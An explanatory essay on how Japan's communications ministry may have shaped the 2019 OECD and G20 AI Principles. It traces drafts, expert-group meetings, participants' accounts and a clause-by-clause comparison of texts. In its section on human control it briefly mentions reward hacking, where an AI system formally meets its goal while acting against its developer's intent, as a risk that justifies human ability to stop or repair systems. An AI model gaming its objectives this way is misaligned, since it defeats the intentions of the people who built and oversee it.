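# Japan's communications ministry and the OECD and G20 AI Principles of 2019

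## The ministry, the OECD committee and what counts as a contribution

The OECD AI Principles are the first principles for artificial intelligence that governments agreed among themselves. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body made up mostly of rich democracies, adopted them on 22 May 2019 as the core of its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The G20's trade and digital economy ministers met in Tsukuba on 8–9 June, with Japan in the chair, and endorsed the OECD principles in their closing statement, according to Informa Connect's *OECD Recommendation and G20 Ministerial Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The G20 AI Principles, an annex to that statement, draw on the OECD text.

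Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC), which is responsible for telecommunications and information policy, counts these results as partly its own work. In the introduction to the Conference toward AI Network Society's *Report 2022* (2022), MIC's expert advisers run the story from a meeting of G7 ministers in Takamatsu, Japan, in April 2016 to the two texts of 2019. MIC made a similar claim in July 2026, in the AI governance section of its annual white paper, *日本におけるAIガバナンス* (2026). There it listed "active input" to the OECD's discussions among the ways in which Japan had shown international leadership. (The credit goes to Japan rather than to the ministry, which is not quite the same thing.)

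The OECD gives a different account in the background note it publishes with the Recommendation. The note begins the history of the OECD's AI work with a Technology Foresight Forum in 2016 and a conference in 2017, and mentions neither Japan nor MIC. It doesn't credit any other single government with the text either, so the omission is weak evidence against MIC's account. Whether the two accounts conflict depends on what MIC was able to do and what "contribution" means.

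### A telecommunications ministry takes up AI

MIC's remit is broad. Its statutory councils include bodies for local public finance, official statistics, the radio spectrum and telecommunications disputes, according to *Japan's Response to New Technologies* by Kozuka, a law professor at Gakushuin University in Tokyo. Kozuka finds the ministry's involvement in AI unsurprising, because the connected society that Japanese planners had in mind around 2015 would run on wired and wireless telecommunications, which were MIC's responsibility.

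The ministry called its subject "AI networking". In July 2017, MIC's advisers published draft guidelines for developers, *国際的な議論のためのＡＩ開発ガイドライン案* (the 2017 development draft). The draft uses the term for a process in which AI systems connect to the internet or another communications network, and networks then form among AI systems or between AI systems and other kinds of systems.

This was also the case for international guidelines. Companies would supply AI services across borders, as they already did with other online services, so developers, service providers, users and governments in different countries needed to share the same guidelines. Tsuchiya (2018), in *Towards AI Network Society*, gave the same reason on MIC's behalf. The network idea also determined the scope of the 2017 development draft, which covered any AI system capable of connecting to a network and excluded work inside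 a laboratory or a secured test environment.

MIC's advisers wanted all this to lead to a "Wisdom Network Society", in which people live alongside AI networks and combine data, information and knowledge freely and safely. Kozuka thinks the idea is too abstract, and maybe too idealistic, to be an actual policy goal.

### The AI Network Society Conference

MIC started in early 2015 with a study group of twelve engineers, economists and industry representatives, none of them lawyers. The second body, which met from February to June 2016, had 47 members, including a few lawyers. Its interim report contained the eight principles that MIC's minister, Sanae Takaichi, put to the G7 ministers in Takamatsu (the 2016 proposal), according to MIC's terms of reference for the next body, *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 開催要綱（改）*.

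That successor, the Conference toward AI Network Society, or AI Network Society Conference, began work in October 2016. Its first task was to prepare draft guidelines for international discussion. It was also to assess the effects and risks of AI networking in each part of society and the economy. Osamu Sudoh, then a professor at the University of Tokyo, chaired it. Kozuka counts 34 members and four advisers. Most members were academics, but the presidents or chairmen of NTT Data, NEC, Fujitsu, Hitachi, IBM Japan, Microsoft Japan and the AI company Preferred Networks were also members, as was a public policy director from Google. One subcommittee, under Susumu Hirano of Chuo University, worked on the development principles, and another, under Hideaki Shiroyama of the University of Tokyo, worked on impact assessment. Meetings were open in principle and MIC put the papers on its website, so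 the Tokyo half of this history is well documented.

The head of MIC's research arm, the Institute for Information and Communications Policy, convened the Conference, and the institute's staff ran it. This was unusual because Japanese ministries normally take important policies to statutory councils or to study groups convened by a bureau or division. Kozuka connects the Conference's informality with the decision not to seek legislation, since a proposal for law reform would have needed a more formal forum. The informality left members free to discuss self-driving cars and medicine, which other ministries oversee, but it also meant that their drafts did not represent the view of the Japanese government as a whole.

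Takaichi told its first meeting, on 31 October 2016, that she wanted to lead the international discussion actively, together with the G7 and the OECD, according to the minutes, MIC's *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 第１回 議事概要* (2016). In her new year message, printed as ITUジャーナル's *年頭挨拶* (2017), she promised a central role in shaping and speeding up that discussion. Kozuka calls this exceptional for a government that had usually been reactive in international efforts to harmonise law. These statements don't show that MIC succeeded, but they do show what it intended from the beginning, so its later claims are not just hindsight.

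The members wanted restraint. At that first meeting Toshiya Jitsuzumi, then at Kyushu University, argued that nobody could foresee everything AI would bring, so the guidelines should set basic principles and leave the particulars to later generations. Koichi Hori of the University of Tokyo wanted to use the market, so that customers would prefer systems that met the guidelines and developers would profit from compliance. Takehiro Ohya of Keio University liked the idea but warned that people's choices in a market can override the interests of minorities, and said some rights should not be traded. Business also wanted restraint, and the association JANE asked for a free and open environment for AI development in its comments to MIC on the planned guidelines.

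The result was soft law, meaning written standards that have no legal force but that their drafters hope people will follow. The Conference explained in the preface to the 2017 development draft that international guidelines should not aim at regulation because AI technology was still developing. Kozuka calls this approach "state-induced self-regulation" and notes that the draft has no means of enforcement and avoids the question of who pays when an AI system causes harm. He suggests that developers might still gain a kind of safe harbour, because following the guidelines could help show that they had acted without bad motives.

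### The Cabinet Office and METI

MIC shared the subject with two other parts of the government. In January 2016, on the advice of a council under the Cabinet Office, the Cabinet had adopted "Society 5.0", a plan for a society that closely integrates cyberspace and physical space. MIC's studies were older, but the Cabinet's plan ranked higher. In spring 2018 the Cabinet Office set up its own group to write AI principles, and the papers given to the group included MIC's 2017 development draft. The group produced the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI (the Social Principles), seven principles that the government adopted in March 2019.

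The Conference's *Report 2020 (Outline)* (2020) includes a diagram of the division of labour. In the diagram, the Social Principles are for society at large, especially the legislature and the administration. Developers and businesses should write their own principles, with practical help from MIC's guidelines. A note on MIC's side reads "Contribution to global discussion (OECD, etc.)".

Here MIC's own body is attributing the OECD role to MIC. The ministry's role at the G20 is less clear-cut. According to 上河辺, in *AI に関する国際的なルールメイキングと生成 AI のインパクト*, a paper for the Japanese foundation JIPDEC, the text that Japan proposed to the G20 in 2019 was the Social Principles, as the unified position of the whole government.

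The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) played a smaller role than MIC before 2019. Like the Cabinet Office, it sent observers to MIC's Conference. Its guidelines on putting AI principles into practice came only in 2021 and 2022, and it issued joint guidelines for business with MIC in April 2024. 飯野 (2024) sets out this chronology for METI in *AI事業者ガイドライン(第1.0版)について*. MIC also produced the unofficial Japanese translation of the Recommendation, the OECD's *人工知能に関する理事会勧告* (2019), which is a small sign that it handled the OECD work in Tokyo.

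### How the OECD makes a Recommendation

In May 2018 the OECD's Committee on Digital Economy Policy (CDEP), where member governments deal with digital policy, agreed to form a group of experts to work out the scope of possible AI principles. The group, known as AIGO, had more than 50 members from government, industry, trade unions, civil society, universities and the technical community, and it met four times. AIGO could only advise CDEP, which wrote the draft Recommendation from the group's final paper, consulted other OECD bodies and approved the draft at a special meeting. The Council, the OECD's governing body, then adopted the Recommendation at ministerial level.

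So a government could try to influence the text through an expert in AIGO, through its delegates in CDEP, and finally in the Council. CDEP is now the Digital Policy Committee. Since 2022 the OECD has used the abbreviation AIGO for a permanent working party made up mainly of national officials, so in recent documents AIGO usually refers to the working party and not the experts of 2018.

The Council can also issue Decisions, which bind every member that does not abstain, but a Recommendation is not legally binding. The OECD treats it as a political commitment and expects "Adherents", meaning all member states and any non-members that choose to join, to do their best to carry it out. 第一生命経済研レポート (2019) lists 36 members and six other countries as Adherents in 2019. Adherents are to promote the five principles among everyone who builds or operates AI systems, and to apply five further recommendations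 in their own policies, for example by investing in AI research and preparing workers for changes in the labour market. The Recommendation contains no penalty for a government that does nothing. The committee reports to the Council on implementation, and first did so in 2024.

Recommendations were a standard OECD instrument long before anyone proposed one on AI, so the non-binding form is weak evidence of MIC's influence, even though MIC had asked for a non-binding instrument in 2016. The match mainly shows that MIC had picked a suitable forum.

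The two tracks, in Tokyo and in Paris, where the OECD has its seat, fit together as follows.

- February 2016: MIC's policy institute convenes the forerunner of the AI Network Society Conference.
- 29 April 2016: Takaichi presents eight principles to the G7 ministers in Takamatsu, as The Japan Times (2016) reported that day.
- 31 October 2016: the AI Network Society Conference holds its first meeting.
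- 28 July 2017: the Conference publishes the 2017 development draft, with nine principles.
- 17 July 2018: the Conference issues its *Draft AI Utilization Principles* (2018), for users and service providers (the 2018 utilisation draft).
- September 2018 to February 2019: AIGO meets four times.
- March 2019: CDEP approves the draft Recommendation on 14–15 March; Japan adopts the Social Principles later in the month.
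- 22 May and 8–9 June 2019: the OECD Council adopts the Recommendation; G20 ministers agree on the G20 AI Principles in Tsukuba.

### Four meanings of "contribution"

MIC may have put AI principles on the international agenda, supplied money and staff, shaped the wording, or helped spread the finished text to more countries. It could have done any of these without the others, and each leaves different evidence.

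The evidence for agenda-setting consists of dated records of who proposed what and, above all, later statements by other bodies that they were following up the proposal. There is some evidence of this kind from the OECD, which begins the chronology of its AI work in one slide presentation with the April 2016 meeting in Japan. The background note to the Recommendation does not mention that meeting. Even if the records clearly showed that MIC came first, the OECD might have reached the subject without it, because others were writing AI principles at about the same time, including the researchers and industry leaders behind the Asilomar Principles.

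The evidence for contributions of money and staff is more reliable and comes from budgets, lists of seconded officials and conference programmes. Tsuchiya, for instance, lists the OECD's October 2017 AI conference in Paris as held with MIC. Such support keeps a subject on an organisation's agenda, but it doesn't show who wrote which sentence.

Wording is the hardest contribution to prove. The obvious method is to compare MIC's drafts with the OECD text of 2019, because the OECD revised the Recommendation in 2023 and 2024. MIC's finished guidelines for AI users appeared in August 2019, too late to have influenced the Recommendation, so only the 2018 utilisation draft can count. Resemblance alone is also poor evidence, because MIC's 2016 proposal, *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*, cited the OECD's existing guidelines on privacy and security as references. A phrase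 common to both texts may therefore have come from the OECD.

Ideas could also have passed from one text to the other through companies as easily as through a ministry. The American business association USCIB wrote in 2019 that experts from Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft "actively shaped" the Recommendation through the expert group, and Google, IBM and Microsoft also had people in MIC's Conference. But such claims are easy to make. USCIB's has the same standing as MIC's claim of "active input", and both come from bodies with an interest in the credit. Much better evidence would be an unusual idea that appears first in a MIC draft, together with a record or a participant's account of someone bringing it to the OECD.

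Spreading the text is easier to establish, since lists of countries and dates show who accepted it and when. Japan chaired the G20 when its members agreed to principles taken from an OECD document. Those members include China, India and Russia, which do not belong to the OECD. But the credit for this goes to Japan as a whole, and MIC's share is hard to separate from that of the Cabinet Office, whose Social Principles were the text Japan had proposed to the G20.

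## Meeting records and participants' accounts, 2016 to May 2019

MIC's involvement began with a single-sheet handout for the G7 ministers at Takamatsu in April 2016. In it, MIC listed eight principles for AI research and development: transparency, user assistance, controllability, security, safety, privacy, ethics and accountability. MIC asked the ministers only to "begin discussions and considerations" on an international guideline. It mentioned the OECD only for its existing guidelines and did not propose that the OECD do this work.

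The Japan Times reported that Takaichi said that day that her colleagues had generally supported her call for further discussion. Masahiko Tominaga, a MIC vice-minister, made a stronger claim in December 2017 at the Internet Governance Forum, an annual United Nations meeting on internet policy. According to the live captions in the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2017* (2017), he said the ministers had agreed to her proposal that the G7 take the lead. According to a later English report on MIC's website, the Takamatsu meeting "triggered active international discussions at G7 and OECD". By 2026, the Japanese government's AI guidelines for business described Japan as leading the discussions in the G7, the G20 and the OECD. The claims became stronger over time, but neither Takaichi nor Tominaga said that the G7 had adopted the eight principles, and the report from the day is evidence only of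 a willingness to keep talking.

### The OECD before its expert group

Wonki Min, the South Korean official who chaired CDEP, recalled in 2017 that MIC had "initially expressed interest in an AI event held in Paris in 2016", in the words of Digital Watch's session report. He presumably meant the OECD's Technology Foresight Forum. "Expressed interest" could mean that MIC wanted the event to happen or just that it sent people.

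G7 ministers discussed AI again in Turin in September 2017, two months after MIC's advisers published the development draft. Tominaga later quoted the Turin declaration as recognising that AI could bring "immense benefits to economies and societies" and that all stakeholders had a role. He didn't say that the ministers had taken up any of the draft's nine principles.

There is firmer evidence that Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) was involved in Paris the following month. The OECD hosted a conference there on 26–27 October, "AI: Intelligent Machines, Smart Policies", which MIC announced as a joint event in *Holding International Conferences on AI* (2017). The OECD called it "the OECD conference" in its abstract of the proceedings. Labour ministries, data protection authorities, consumer protection agencies and space agencies joined the usual digital policy officials.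 According to the OECD's abstract, participants broadly agreed that the rapid development of AI called for national and international policy frameworks. This was close to what Takaichi had wanted from the G7, and MIC had helped bring the participants together, but their call for policy frameworks left open whether anyone should write principles.

The OECD had not decided that question by the end of the year. This is clear from the workshop where Tominaga spoke, held in Geneva on 20 December under the same title as the Paris conference. According to the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2017 WS #93 AI* (2017), an OECD employee had proposed it together with Yuki Yokomori, an MIC official seconded to the OECD. The planned agenda gave Tominaga 15 minutes and the other invited panellists seven or eight each. He presented the nine principles and explained that MIC's advisers had prepared their draft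 for discussion in bodies such as the G7 and the OECD.

Anne Carblanc, who headed the OECD's digital economy policy division, spoke next. The captions attribute her talk to a Microsoft employee, but Digital Watch has the right name. She said the OECD was still taking stock of who was doing what and would begin its analysis early in 2018. After that, she said, if it got solid measurements of AI's effects, "we might work on high level principles for AI". She had in mind a non-binding framework that governments could use as a checklist when making policy.

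MIC was clearly early, since it already had a full draft when the OECD was still considering whether to write one. But twenty months after Takamatsu, the OECD had still not committed to doing so. CDEP agreed to form an expert group in May 2018, five months after the workshop. MIC may have helped to persuade it, but there were other pressures too. Carblanc told the workshop that AI had risen to the top of the policy agenda in many countries, inside and outside the OECD. At the same session, a speaker from the engineers' association IEEE described more than 13 working groups on AI, with over 300 experts.

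### MIC's people at the OECD

Like Yokomori, Nobuhisa Nishigata came to the OECD from MIC, where he had held a range of posts. He worked at the OECD as an economist and AI policy analyst from 2017 to 2021. He helped to organise the Geneva workshop and, by his own account, took part in both scoping and developing the AI Principles. He gives this career history in *Greetings from Hosting Government*, a presentation he made after returning to MIC.

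Nishigata's work at the OECD is a more direct connection to the text than any conference. OECD staff prepare papers for its committees and expert groups, so an analyst working on the principles would have seen drafts that most national delegates never saw. But he was working for the OECD at the time, and in his résumé he doesn't describe himself as putting forward MIC's positions or mention any passage that he wrote. MIC still had someone with inside knowledge of the process, which is useful to a ministry even if he never argued its case.

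### Two professors in a group of 55

The OECD's *Guidelines for ONE AI members* (2024) describes AIGO, the group that CDEP formed, as informal. According to *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, from the OECD's trade union advisory committee (TUAC), national delegations and the OECD's advisory committees nominated most of the experts, and the OECD invited a few more.

The OECD's list of participants names 55 members, including two from Japan, Osamu Sudoh and Susumu Hirano. Both appear as university professors, but Sudoh chaired MIC's AI Network Society Conference, and Hirano had led the Conference's work on the development principles. The OECD also thanks nine other experts for their contributions, including Kentaro Kotsuki, director of policy research at MIC's Institute for Information and Communications Policy, which ran the Conference. So all three Japanese participants came from MIC's AI project.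 The Cabinet Office had no official there, though Sudoh also chaired its group on AI principles.

Japan's delegation was ordinary in size. South Korea and the United States had three members each. Min, by then a vice-minister at South Korea's science and ICT ministry, chaired AIGO as well as CDEP. AIGO had two subgroups. A Mexican telecommunications commissioner and a Slovenian researcher co-moderated the one on what AI is, and an American science official and a French research director co-moderated the one on the life cycle of an AI system. These posts mattered because the OECD's paper on AIGO's deliberations presents a common understanding of an AI system and a framework for its life cycle as particular results of the group's work. The lack of a Japanese moderator is decent evidence that others led on the definitions. It is weaker evidence that others led on the principles, because the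 whole group discussed those.

AIGO met first in Paris on 24–25 September 2018. At the second meeting, in Paris on 12 November, members looked at draft principles. Sudoh and Hirano outlined MIC's 2017 development draft and 2018 utilisation draft, and reported on the discussions in the Cabinet Office's group. They did so "insisting on reflecting the suggestions by MIC and the Cabinet Office", according to Chuo University's *Prof. Hirano and Prof. Sudoh attend the meeting* (2019). ("Insisting" may just be a stiff translation of a Japanese verb for arguing a case.)

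The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) hosted the third meeting on 16–17 January 2019. Chuo University reported that Sudoh and Hirano again came to share MIC's two drafts, but now pressed AIGO to reflect the Cabinet Office's draft of the Social Principles. Sudoh had presented that draft at a policy congress at MIT the day before. The change matters in judging how much credit MIC deserves, because by January the Japanese experts were lobbying for a text that belonged to the government as a whole rather than to MIC, although MIC's ideas may have survived in it.

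The UAE's AI ministry hosted the fourth meeting in Dubai in February 2019. The World Government Summit's programme lists it as the *Last meeting of AIGO*.

Chuo University's two reports are the closest thing to a record of what the Japanese members did at the meetings, but they are also publicity. Hirano was preparing a new faculty at Chuo, and Sudoh was about to join it. The university says the OECD started work on draft principles partly because of the two men's efforts. AIGO already had a draft to look at on 12 November, so the university must mean earlier efforts, which it does not describe. It also calls both visits a "great success" and says that foreign members recognised Japan's contribution, but it does not name any of those members or identify any changes made to the draft.

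Other members had their own lists, and some of the ideas in the texts Sudoh and Hirano were arguing for already had other supporters. TUAC had published its priorities for AI in November 2017, including a requirement that humans stay in command and a right to explanation. IEEE had a member in the group and another person among the nine additional experts.

The OECD's work may also have influenced Japan's. The Washington think tank CSIS writes in *Norms in New Technological Domains* that the Cabinet Office published the Social Principles partly to address issues surrounding the OECD's principles. This is plausible because the Cabinet Office's group and AIGO were drafting during the same months. Sudoh chaired the Cabinet Office's group and sat in AIGO, so he could have carried suggestions in either direction, and a similarity between the two texts would not show which came first.

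### The adoption in May 2019

All 36 OECD members and six non-members (Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania) signed up to the Recommendation on 22 May 2019, according to *OECD recommendation on Artificial Intelligence adopted* (2019), by Japan's delegation to the OECD. Watanabe, a MIC vice-minister, represented Japan at the signing ceremony. He called the adoption significant for international society and said that AI had to gain people's trust and that Japan wanted to take the discussion further in the G20 on the basis of the Recommendation.

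The choice of speaker is good evidence that MIC handled the OECD work for the Japanese government. Judging by the delegation's summary, Watanabe does not seem to have claimed credit for any of the text. The delegation wrote only that Japan had been "actively supporting" the OECD's study of AI since 2016. The Paris conference and the secondment support this modest claim.

### What the participants said

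The earliest account is from Min, who opened the 2017 Geneva workshop by thanking MIC for its support, which he said had made the session possible. As a South Korean official, he had no national reason to exaggerate Japan's role. But moderators routinely thank co-organisers, and he was talking about a 90-minute workshop. He did not say that MIC had persuaded CDEP to write principles, and CDEP had not yet agreed to write any.

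Jerry Sheehan, the OECD's director for science, technology and innovation, is a better witness because he works for the organisation that produced the Recommendation. In an interview in March 2024, he told Japan SPOTLIGHT that the OECD's work on AI had begun "as early as 2016, and with a good push from Japan", and that this had let the OECD start developing the 2019 Recommendation.

Some of this is probably courtesy. Sheehan was speaking to a Japanese magazine a few months after the OECD had supported Japan's G7 project on generative AI, the Hiroshima AI Process, and in the same interview he credited Japan with supporting the creation of the Global Partnership on AI. But courtesy did not require him to date the push to 2016, and that date fits MIC's account. He named Japan, not MIC, but MIC is the obvious candidate, given who presented the proposal at Takamatsu and who co-organised the conference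 in Paris. He describes a push to begin and does not discuss the wording.

A slide on Japan's contribution to international AI rules in Yoichi Iida's *AIを含むデジタル分野のガバナンス議論の状況* (2025) shows MIC's two drafts and the Cabinet Office's Social Principles as "input" to CDEP and AIGO. Japan adopted the Social Principles only after CDEP had approved the draft Recommendation, so the finished document came too late to be input. An earlier draft did reach AIGO through Sudoh and Hirano, and the slide is fair if Iida means that draft. Iida advises MIC and now chairs CDEP's successor, so he is well placed to know what happened, but he also has an interest in a version that reflects well on both institutions.

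MIC claims "active input" in its 2026 white paper, but this adds little to Iida's slide because both come from the same ministry. The claim also doesn't show what the OECD did with that input.

The strongest claim of Japanese influence comes from the National Bureau of Asian Research, an American think tank with no obvious stake in MIC's reputation. According to its paper *Japan’s Hybrid Approach to AI Governance*, the eight principles of 2016 "were reflected in" the OECD's. But this is a claim about wording, and neither the Takamatsu handout nor the accounts of AIGO's meetings can establish it.

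### Wright's interviews

For *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* (2023), James Wright, an anthropologist who studies the ethics and governance of AI, read official reports and interviewed three expert committee members who had helped write the Japanese documents. The interviews took place in 2021 and lasted about an hour each. All three members said that the Japanese texts had helped set the international agenda and had influenced the OECD principles in particular.

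The agreement among all three interviewees is not strong corroboration, because they were judging the influence of their own work two years after the OECD had produced principles that people wanted credit for. Wright does not name them, so readers can't tell whether any of them had been in AIGO. He also gives no example of a Japanese suggestion that the OECD accepted.

He argues that Japan's AI principles amount to ethics-washing on a national scale, meaning the government adopted attractive principles without changing practice. He thinks officials wanted to lead and to be seen to lead, especially by a domestic audience and ahead of China and South Korea. On this reading, contributing early mattered more to them than the content of the principles.

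Rivalry inside the government may have added to this. One interviewee told Wright that the phrase "AI network society" came out of a "political struggle between three ministries" over which should be responsible for AI. As an industry, AI belonged to METI, and as a technology, to the education and science ministry, but stressing the network made it MIC's. Another interviewee instead attributed the phrase to a Japanese way of thinking in which humans and AI depend on each other. Wright suggests that the rivalry helps explain why officials could treat presenting principles abroad as a triumph in itself.

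Wright offers these motives cautiously, as his own interpretation. The meetings took place and the drafts were under discussion whether or not he is right. If he is right, though, the number of records is weaker evidence of how much Japan contributed, because a ministry that gains at home from being seen to lead abroad has good reason to record every presentation. The Mexican or American members of AIGO may have said just as much in the same meetings without a university publishing a news item about it.

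Some details in the interviews also make MIC's influence harder to trace. A member of the AI Network Society Conference told Wright that the Conference had built its principles by combining existing ones, including those of IEEE and the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation. IEEE had its own people in AIGO, so its ideas could reach the OECD directly. Another interviewee described a dispute between computer scientists, who thought that humans would be unable to control AI, and lawyers, who said that humans must control it. The drafters dealt with this by keeping the text abstract enough for both sides.

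The Cabinet Office's group discussed a principle against military uses of AI, in line with the article of Japan's constitution that renounces war, but dropped it so as not to endanger international consensus. The interviewee who described this concluded that the published principles contained no specifically Japanese values. Dropping the principle was a sensible way to produce a text that other governments could sign, but it also removed the kind of unusual idea that would have been easiest to recognise in the OECD's text.

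There is little doubt that MIC took the initiative early and supported the OECD's work, or that Sudoh and Hirano lobbied. But none of these accounts, even those from the people with the most to gain, mentions a specific suggestion that AIGO or CDEP took up.

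## MIC's drafts compared with the OECD text

The participants' accounts do not show that AIGO or CDEP took anything from MIC's drafts, but the wording of the OECD Recommendation may. The relevant version is the one the OECD adopted in May 2019, before its later revisions.

### The texts

The 2016 proposal has one line for each of its eight principles. For example, MIC described transparency as the ability to explain and verify what an AI network system does, and controllability as control by humans.

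The 2017 development draft kept all eight principles and added a ninth, collaboration, under which developers should consider whether their systems can connect to and work with other systems. Tsuchiya groups the nine by purpose. Collaboration is meant to increase the benefits of AI, while user assistance and accountability are meant to make people more willing to accept it. The other six (transparency, controllability, safety, security, privacy and ethics) are meant to reduce risks. The draft also added a commentary on each principle. The commentaries matter more here than the ninth principle because the one-line versions have too little detail to compare with the OECD text.

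The ten principles of the 2018 utilisation draft are for users and service providers. Seven carry over from 2017, with ethics renamed "human dignity and individual autonomy". Proper utilisation, data quality and fairness are new as headings, and controllability and user assistance disappear. Much of the draft consists of questions the Conference had not yet answered, such as when a human should have to review an AI system's judgement.

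The Government of Japan's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* start from the values of dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability. Their seven principles cover human-centricity, education and literacy, privacy, security, fair competition, innovation, and fairness, accountability and transparency, which form a single principle.

The OECD's five principles are:

- 1.1 inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
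- 1.2 human-centred values and fairness
- 1.3 transparency and explainability
- 1.4 robustness, security and safety
- 1.5 accountability

Its five recommendations to governments are:

- 2.1 investing in AI research and development
- 2.2 fostering a digital ecosystem for AI, including ways to share data
- 2.3 shaping a policy environment that helps AI move from research into use
- 2.4 building people's skills and preparing for changes in the labour market
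- 2.5 international co-operation

In 2019, MIC compared its two drafts with seven other texts in a table. The matches below are based on MIC's but differ in a few places.

| MIC principle | Drafts | Nearest OECD provision, 2019 | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 2016, 2017, 2018 | 1.3; also 1.4(b) on traceability | Close |
| Accountability | 2016, 2017, 2018 | 1.5 | Same name, different content |
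| Controllability | 2016, 2017 | 1.2(b) on human determination | Partial |
| Safety | 2016, 2017, 2018 | 1.4(a) and (c) | Close, but from 2017 MIC's covers only harm through actuators or other devices |
| Security | 2016, 2017, 2018 | 1.4(a) and (c) | Close; both refer to older OECD guidelines |
| Privacy | 2016, 2017, 2018 | 1.2(a) and 1.4(c) | Close; both refer to older OECD guidelines |
| Ethics (2018: human dignity and individual autonomy) | 2016, 2017, 2018 | 1.2(a) | Close |
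| User assistance | 2016, 2017 | None | None |
| Collaboration | 2017, 2018 | 2.5(c) on technical standards | Weak; 2.5(c) is for governments |
| Proper utilisation | 2018 | 1.2(b) and 2.4(a), for parts of it | Partial |
| Data quality | 2018 | 2.1(b) on representative open datasets | Weak; MIC lists no match |
| Fairness | 2018 (within ethics in 2017) | 1.2(a) | Close |

The OECD's *AI R&D Guidelines*, an entry in its database of national policies, gives a more generous count, linking the 2017 development draft to nine of the ten OECD headings, all except skills and the labour market. But some of these links are weak. For instance, the draft supports investment in research in only one sentence, in an annex.

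### Transparency

Under the 2017 development draft, developers should consider whether a system's inputs and outputs can be verified and its judgements explained. This applies to systems that could affect people's lives, bodies, freedom, privacy or property. According to a footnote, developers need not disclose algorithms, source code or training data. In 2018 the Conference added that service providers might keep records of inputs and outputs, for example to investigate a self-driving car accident, and might tell people that a service uses AI.

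The OECD text covers nearly all of this. Under 1.3, people should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and those affected by one should be able to understand its outcome. Under 1.4(b), companies should be able to trace the data, processes and decisions behind an outcome. MIC limited the duty to what is reasonable given the technology and its use, and the OECD similarly limited it to what is "appropriate to the context" and "consistent with the state of art".

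The OECD goes further by saying that people harmed by a decision should get enough plain information to challenge it. MIC's drafts have no equivalent. MIC treated explanation mainly as a way to earn trust, and the closest its drafts come to a remedy is a suggestion that companies set up a consultation desk.

### Accountability

All three MIC drafts have a principle of accountability. The usual Japanese word for it, *setsumei sekinin*, literally means "responsibility to explain". The 2017 draft uses the English loanword instead, but its commentary is close to that meaning. The commentary says that developers should give users information, explain the technical characteristics of their systems, and listen to the people concerned, but it doesn't mention paying for damage.

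Compensation appears later, in a footnote in the Conference toward AI Network Society's *Overview of 2019 Report* (2019). The footnote defines accountability as being able to name who is responsible, explain a judgement to the people it affects, and compensate them where necessary. This is a much stronger definition, but the overview is dated 9 August 2019, eleven weeks after the OECD adopted its text.

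Under the OECD's one-sentence principle, "AI actors", meaning those who play an active part in a system's life cycle, should be accountable for its proper functioning and for respecting the other principles, according to their roles. The OECD did not mention compensation or require anyone to name a responsible person. But it made companies answerable for how a system performs, whereas the 2017 draft mainly asked developers to explain it. The shared heading is therefore poor evidence of borrowing in either direction.

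### Human control

Controllability is the most concrete of the principles in the 2017 draft. Developers should test a system in a closed environment before release. They should also consider whether humans, or other trustworthy AI systems, can monitor it effectively and, if necessary, stop it, disconnect it from the network or repair it. A footnote gives one example of the risk, reward hacking, in which a system formally achieves its assigned goal but acts against its developer's intentions.

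In 2018 the emphasis moved from stopping a system to reviewing its judgements. The Conference suggested that the need for human review might depend on whose interests were at stake, how reliable the AI was compared with a person, and how much time there was to decide.

The 2019 OECD text has much less on human control of AI systems than either draft. Section 1.2(b) includes "capacity for human determination" as one example of a safeguard for human rights and democratic values. The text mentions retiring a system only in its definition of the AI life cycle, and it has no provision that operators should be able to switch a system off.

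On 3 May 2024, the OECD added a clause to 1.4 calling for mechanisms that let people override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways (OECD, 2024). Digital Policy Alert counts this as one of three new provisions in the revision. The clause closely resembles MIC's "stop, disconnect, repair" of seven years earlier, but it omits disconnection, the action most specific to networks.

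No known account credits Japan with the clause. The OECD explained it as a response to safety concerns, at a time when the risks of AI were growing with "unprecedented speed and scale". Others besides MIC had asked for an off switch before 2019. The Public Voice's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018), from a coalition set up by an American privacy organisation, include an obligation to terminate systems that humans can no longer control. They also include a "right to human determination", which is closer to the OECD's 2019 phrase than anything in MIC's drafts.

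The OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also reworded 1.2(b), replacing "human determination" with "human agency and oversight". The new phrase is the name of the first requirement in the European Commission's 2019 guidelines.

### What each side lacks

Collaboration is MIC's most distinctive principle and most clearly reflects the ministry's telecommunications role. In the 2017 draft, it covers open interfaces, common data formats, and fair licences for patents essential to technical standards. It also includes a brief warning to developers that connecting their systems to others may have unintended results. The 2018 draft expands this warning into a list of dangers: a fault in one system could spread to others, systems could fail to co-ordinate, or a few could become too influential.

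None of those dangers appears in the OECD text. MIC matched the principle to 2.5(c), which says governments should promote technical standards for "interoperable and trustworthy AI". The word "interoperable" may have come from MIC, since MIC's table has no entry on this point for either the Commission's guidelines or IEEE's. But this is weak evidence, because interoperability is a routine aim of standards policy and the OECD could have included it without Japanese influence.

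The OECD text begins with inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being. The 2017 draft includes the idea that everyone should share in the benefits of AI, but in a preliminary statement of philosophy, not among the nine principles. The drafts have nothing like the OECD's advice on labour markets, which includes training throughout working life, support for people who lose their jobs, and talks between employers and workers.

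One cell in MIC's table quotes a version of 1.2 that differs from the adopted text and seems to come from an earlier stage of the OECD's drafting. It has the words "as well as core labour rights" in square brackets, which negotiators normally put around wording they have not agreed. The adopted version refers to "internationally recognised labour rights". The unions' committee, TUAC, is a far more obvious source for the labour rights wording than MIC.

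The Social Principles are closer to the OECD's opening principle than MIC's own drafts are. Principle 1.1 lists human capabilities and creativity, inclusion, reducing inequalities, and the natural environment. The three values in the Social Principles cover the same subjects in the same order: people's abilities and creativity under dignity, then inclusion, then social disparities and environmental problems under sustainability. Sudoh and Hirano were pressing AIGO to reflect a draft of the Social Principles in January 2019, so AIGO could have borrowed from it.

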